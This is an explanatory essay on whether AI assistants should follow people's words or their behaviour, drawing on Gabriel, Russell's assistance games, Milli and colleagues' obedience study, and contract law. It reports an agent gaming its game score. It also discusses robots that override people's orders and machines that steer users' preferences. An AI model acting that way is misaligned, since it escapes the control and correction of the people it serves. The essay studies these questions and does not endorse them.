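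So even if instructions are only evidence of what a person wants, some actions need the person's permission, and their habits don't give it. Someone who opens their own letters every morning hasn't allowed an assistant to open them. They could give permission without words, by handing the assistant the letters and a paper knife. But permission has to be something the person does towards the assistant, and most of the behavior a system could learn from isn't directed at it. This argument is weaker when an action doesn't need permission. Whether a chatbot replies in Russian or French doesn't affect anyone's rights, so the older disagreement between Enoch and Weltman still matters in that case.

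### Ruling against one's own habits

Gabriel finds three problems with following revealed preferences. People sometimes prefer things that harm them, because they don't know about the harm, are addicted, give far too much weight to the present, or want to hurt themselves. They also have preferences, some of them malicious, about how other people behave, and a system that automatically counted these could make those other people less free. Finally, preferences adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who says that people who have lived with misfortune and little hope may be more easily reconciled to going without.

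Words are a better guide than behavior only for the problem of self-harm, and only when the person has spoken against the habit. A malicious person can give malicious instructions, and someone resigned to having very little will probably ask for little as well as choose little. Gabriel accepts this and warns that even clearly expressed intentions can be irrational, misinformed or unethical. The article raises good objections to relying on behavior, but it doesn't conclude that words should take priority.

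Behavior is also hard to interpret. Any observed behavior is optimal under many different reward functions, a problem that Gabriel, following Ng and Russell, calls degeneracy. The dieter may order dessert because they love sugar, because their friends are having some, or because it comes free with the meal. Only a love of sugar would be a reason to keep chocolate in the house, and the dieter could rule out that explanation in one sentence. Past behavior also reveals little about emergencies and other situations that people rarely face.

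A skeptic can ask why the resolution should count for more than the appetite. People make resolutions to impress others or because a magazine made them feel guilty, and someone who has resolved to give up sugar every January for ten years may want to keep eating it.

Someone who puts words above behaviour can still reply that the dieter is entitled to decide what help they get, whether or not the resolution comes from a truer self. If they want an assistant that makes dessert less convenient, they may have one, even if their friends think they would be happier eating cake. This reply depends on the argument from authority, and anyone who rejects that argument has to decide case by case whether the resolution or the appetite is better evidence.

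### Behavior as the source of information

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell sets out three principles for designing AI systems: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. Russell relies on behavior because people can't necessarily put what they value into words.

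Russell counts speech as behavior, so his view does not rank deeds above words. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) includes commands, requests and permissions in the evidence, along with choices and even inaction. Russell and Enoch agree that a command should be listened to, but they disagree about what it does. Russell's machine treats a command as information about the person's preferences, and those preferences are what the machine has to serve.

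Russell describes this as an assistance game between a person who knows the reward function and a robot that has to maximize it without knowing it. The person can deliberately teach the robot, and the robot can take this into account. An instruction may then count for much more than an unguarded habit because the person gave it in order to be understood, but the principle doesn't determine how much more.

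One reason to give weight to what people do is that instructions leave things out. Gabriel mentions the computer game CoastRunners, in which an artificial agent trained to maximize its score circled indefinitely instead of finishing the race. Anyone who had watched people play would have seen that they were trying to finish. Behaviour also shows unwritten exceptions. If a sign tells workers to wear hard hats on the site at all times, but they all take them off in the canteen, a robot that reported them at lunch would have misunderstood the rule. A written instruction also stays the same when its author changes their mind.

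These are strong reasons to consult behavior, but each is matched by a reason for caution. People make mistakes, and a machine that assumed they always choose well might conclude from a losing move that a chess player wanted to lose. Behavior can also mislead when no one has made a mistake. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell describes someone who takes money from a cash machine, steps back and does it again. They might seem to be trying to get around the withdrawal limit, until you notice the camera filming them and realize that they are acting in a movie.

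Past behavior goes out of date too. Russell asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035, or some average of the two. The machine could also change the person by gradually steering their preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes this a general objection to satisfying preferences. If interacting with a system partly creates people's preferences, satisfying those preferences can't show whether the system respected their choices or shaped what they wanted.

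That objection applies to words as well, since a persuasive assistant can change what people ask for. But the assistant can't have influenced an instruction that someone gave before they used it. If a person's viewing habits drift after a year with a recommendation system, what they said at the start is some of the only evidence of what they wanted before the drift.

### When a robot does better by disobeying

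*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out when a robot that infers what a person wants will serve them better than a robot that obeys. It gives neither words nor behaviour priority by default. In each round, the person orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The person knows their own reward function but doesn't always order the best action. The better an action is, the more likely they are to order it, which is the usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning.

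The obedient robot always carries out the latest order. The inferring robot uses all the orders so far to estimate the reward function, then takes whichever action scores best, even if the person ordered something else. The researchers compare the two by what they call the autonomy advantage:

advantage = average reward of the robot's action − average reward of the ordered action

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. Milli and colleagues prove that the ideal inferring robot, which averages over all possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities, has an expected advantage of at least zero in every round. It does strictly better than the obedient robot unless the person always gives the best possible order.

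Suppose 90% of someone's orders are the best ones available. After enough rounds, the robot has learned what the person wants, so it carries out those orders and replaces the other 10% with something better. The robot can improve more on the orders of a person who makes more mistakes, but it also takes longer to learn what that person wants, because their orders are poorer evidence.

The result assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed, that each round is independent of the last, and that the robot has a correct model of both the person's possible preferences and how they make mistakes. A robot built on these assumptions could treat a change of mind as an error. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) relaxes the first assumption by letting the person's preferences change from round to round. The person knows their current preferences, but the assistant sees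 only what the person does.

A wrong model of the person can reverse the result. Suppose a robot that books flights considers only the price. The flights cost $200, $300 and $400, and the person orders the $300 one because it is the only direct flight. In the model that Milli and colleagues use, rewards are weighted sums of features, so a reward based on price alone can only rise or fall with the price. The best flight is then always the cheapest or the most expensive, so the robot will never book the $300 one, however often the person orders it. If the model also included the number of stops, the order would make sense and the robot could follow it.

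In simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features, robots whose models lacked some of the features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than robots with the correct model, and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. A model of a person that is too complicated is therefore much safer than one that is too simple.

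A wrong estimate of how often the person makes mistakes matters less for a robot that picks the single reward function that makes the orders so far most probable. Changing the estimate rescales the inferred rewards but leaves their ranking the same, so the robot takes the same actions. The ideal robot averages over reward functions, so its actions can change with the estimate.

After a single order, this simpler robot will follow that order as long as some reward in its model would make it the best choice (the researchers have to cap the size of the rewards for this to work). Milli and colleagues based a test on this behaviour. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks each time whether it would have followed the order if it had no other evidence. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. The flight robot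 would fail this test whenever the person ordered the $300 flight. In the simulation, robots with the test did better than those without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

The robot's only evidence against a person's latest order is their earlier orders, so the paper doesn't compare words with conduct. It supports the narrower claim that earlier orders can justify overriding the latest one if the robot understands the person well enough. The simulated people also had simple preferences and made mistakes exactly as the model assumes, unlike real people. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

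The paper's reward also depends only on how good the action was, not on who decided on it. If people care about having their orders followed, including some of the bad ones, then a robot whose model omits this is missing a feature and, by the paper's results, will disobey too often.

### Pointing out the conflict

An assistant that notices a conflict can say so and ask what the person wants. This is often the best policy, because the person may not know about the conflict and can usually resolve it in a few words. It also fits Russell's approach, in which a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to check with them.

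The drawback is the cost in time and attention. A simple rule is to ask when

probability of guessing wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Suppose answering a clarifying question takes the user 30 seconds, and redoing a translation into the wrong language takes 5 minutes. If the assistant has a 10% chance of guessing wrong, the average time lost by guessing is also 30 seconds, so it makes no difference whether it asks. If the translation is going to a client and a mistake would take two hours to fix, guessing loses 12 minutes on average and the assistant should ask. Asking is also more worthwhile when one answer settles many cases. "Should I use French from now on?" takes the same 30 seconds to answer and may cover the next twenty replies.

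This calculation leaves out what happens when questions become routine. People who get dozens a day may start approving everything without reading, and then their answers are no longer good evidence of what they want.

Some systems also act too fast to ask. Gabriel points out that if powerful AI systems work at superhuman speed, people may be unable to direct them immediately and continuously, so the systems will need to make sound decisions by default. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) add in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that more autonomy brings more potential for accidents from misinterpreted instructions. Asking is therefore most valuable for highly autonomous assistants, which are also the ones people least want to supervise. People can help in advance by giving a reason along with the instruction. Sumers and colleagues showed that instructions work better for an agent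 with little autonomy, while descriptions of what the person values work better for one that will have to act independently.

An assistant that asks the dieter about dessert and then follows the answer has already decided that a new statement outranks the habit. Anyone who doubts the dieter's words because they don't match the dieter's behaviour should also doubt the answer, since it is just more words. Asking still resolves mistakes, forgotten exceptions and outdated instructions, which are probably the most common causes of conflict. It helps much less when a person sincerely says one thing and keeps doing another.

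### How contract law ranks words and conduct

Courts have long dealt with people who write one thing and do another. In the United States, the main rules for sales of goods are in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with variations. The New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014) sets out New York's version of section 1-303.

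Suppose a contract requires a supplier to deliver every Monday. For months, the supplier delivers on Wednesday and the buyer accepts the goods without complaint. This can count as a "course of performance" if the buyer knew about the delays and had a chance to object. A court should then read the written term and the conduct as consistent if it reasonably can. If it can't, as with "Monday" and "Wednesday", the written term prevails.

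But the buyer may still lose. Although the conduct doesn't change what the words mean, under the same section it can help show that the buyer waived the Monday deadline or agreed to change it. The law firm Benesch warns buyers that if they accept late deliveries over a sustained period, they may give up the term they later want to enforce.

The official comments on an earlier version of the rule give conduct more weight. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, what the parties do under an agreement is "the best indication" of what they meant by it. If it is hard to tell whether an act interprets a term or waives it, waiver is the preferred reading where this keeps contracts flexible and prevents hardship, partly because a party can reinstate a right it has waived. A single occasion isn't enough for a course of performance, but a case note describes a court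 that let a jury treat two occasions of price protection as showing how the seller understood the contract.

The translation prompt fits this scheme well. The user asked for Russian, and French replies can't change what that instruction means, however many there are. But if the user read several French replies and kept asking questions without objecting, they may have waived the instruction. A single French reply would not be enough to show a waiver, and neither would many replies that the user never read.

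The analogy weakens here because waiver partly protects the other side, such as a supplier who has reorganized its deliveries around Wednesday and would suffer if the buyer insisted on Monday. An AI assistant loses nothing by going back to Russian after ten French replies. Russell notes that the robot in an assistance game, unlike a human employee, has no interests of its own. The assistant should therefore be slower than a court to conclude that the user has given up the instruction, unless other people have come to rely on the practice, such as colleagues who have been reading the French replies.

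### A manager, an editor and a dieter

A manager tells the AI system that handles office email never to send customer files outside the company, but regularly forwards such files to a private address to work on them at home. If an employee asks the system to do the same for them, it should refuse. The manager may be careless or may believe that managers are exempt, but neither would give the employee permission.

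The argument from behavior would be stronger if the manager had watched employees forward files for months without objecting. Even then, the rule exists partly to protect customers, who haven't waived that protection. If the manager orders the system to forward a file, the conflict is between two instructions, and the answer depends on whether the manager has the authority to make exceptions. Developers' written rules, such as OpenAI's chain of command, address such questions. The system can also mention in one sentence that the order breaks the manager's own rule, and this may be how the manager learns that the rule is unworkable.

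Behavior is much stronger evidence of what an overseer wants in the case of an editor. The style guide forbids a comma before "and" in a list, but the editor has added one to each of the last thirty articles that an AI system drafted. Unlike the manager's emails, these corrections were addressed to the writer and concern the same work the guide covers. The editor made them deliberately and had thirty chances to do otherwise. A system that kept leaving out the comma because of the guide would be putting the guide's wording ahead of what the editor appears to want.

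The system should still look for a reading that reconciles the guide with the corrections. Perhaps all thirty lists were long, and the editor adds the comma only where a sentence would otherwise be confusing. The guide may also belong to the publisher, in which case the editor can decide how their own section reads but not what the guide requires elsewhere. The system should follow the corrections in this editor's articles and ask once whether the guide needs changing. After only one correction, which could be a slip, it should keep following the guide.

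The dieter is the hardest of the three cases, partly because "I want to give up sugar" doesn't tell the assistant to do anything specific. It is a good reason for the assistant not to add dessert to the weekly shopping unprompted, even if the dieter regularly buys it. But when the dieter says "order me the cheesecake", that is a newer and more specific instruction, and the assistant has no permission to override it with the old statement. Refusing would repeat the mistake of the friend who cancelled the french fries.

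*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues instead that AI systems should follow norms suited to their role, which for a general assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. This helps explain why the same dieter might expect a delivery app to bring the cheesecake without comment and a diet coach to say something first. But people could easily disagree about what a good general assistant would do.

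Now suppose the dieter had said, "Don't let me order dessert, even if I ask." They have consented to interference, so the assistant may refuse. Weltman adds that when someone has made such an unusual request, you should probably check that they haven't withdrawn their consent. But if the assistant checks while the dieter is ordering, it is asking at just the moment when they wanted to be overruled. If it never checks, it may hold them to a rule they have sincerely given up. The dieter could avoid some of this by agreeing, when they set the rule, that cancelling it takes effect only the next morning, so that they could still change their mind but not in time to order dessert that night.
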